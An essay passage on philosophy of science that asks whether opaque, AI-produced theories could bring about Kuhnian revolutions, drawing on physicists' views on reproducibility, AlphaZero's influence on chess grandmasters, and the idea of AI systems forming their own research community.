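In *AI's black box problem*, Malone quotes the physicist David Sutherland, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Another physicist, Admir Greljo, told her that people could check a fully autonomous machine's results by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Such checks could give scientists good reason to trust a theory, but would not be enough for them to understand its concepts.

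Kuhn's 1990 definition of a revolution supports Walker's conclusion about human science, because people cannot adopt a kind that only a machine can apply. But they may be able to adopt a kind without being able to explain it. If the grandmasters really learned AlphaZero's ideas, they can use concepts that nobody has managed to describe fully. A theory that scientists could learn only in this way might still start a revolution in their field.

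Even a completely opaque theory could change a science's standards. Scientists who came to depend on a machine's predictions might stop demanding that somebody understand them, as eighteenth-century physicists stopped demanding a mechanism for gravity. That would be a revolution in the broader sense Kuhn used in 1962. But unlike Newton's readers, who could apply his law to new problems themselves, these scientists would have to consult the machine each time.

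AI systems might also form their own research community, training newcomers on shared examples and criticising one another's results. Kuhn's account of how a group uses a paradigm does not obviously require the group's members to be human. Such a community could then have a revolution in its own science, and people who wanted to follow it would have to learn the new kinds from examples.
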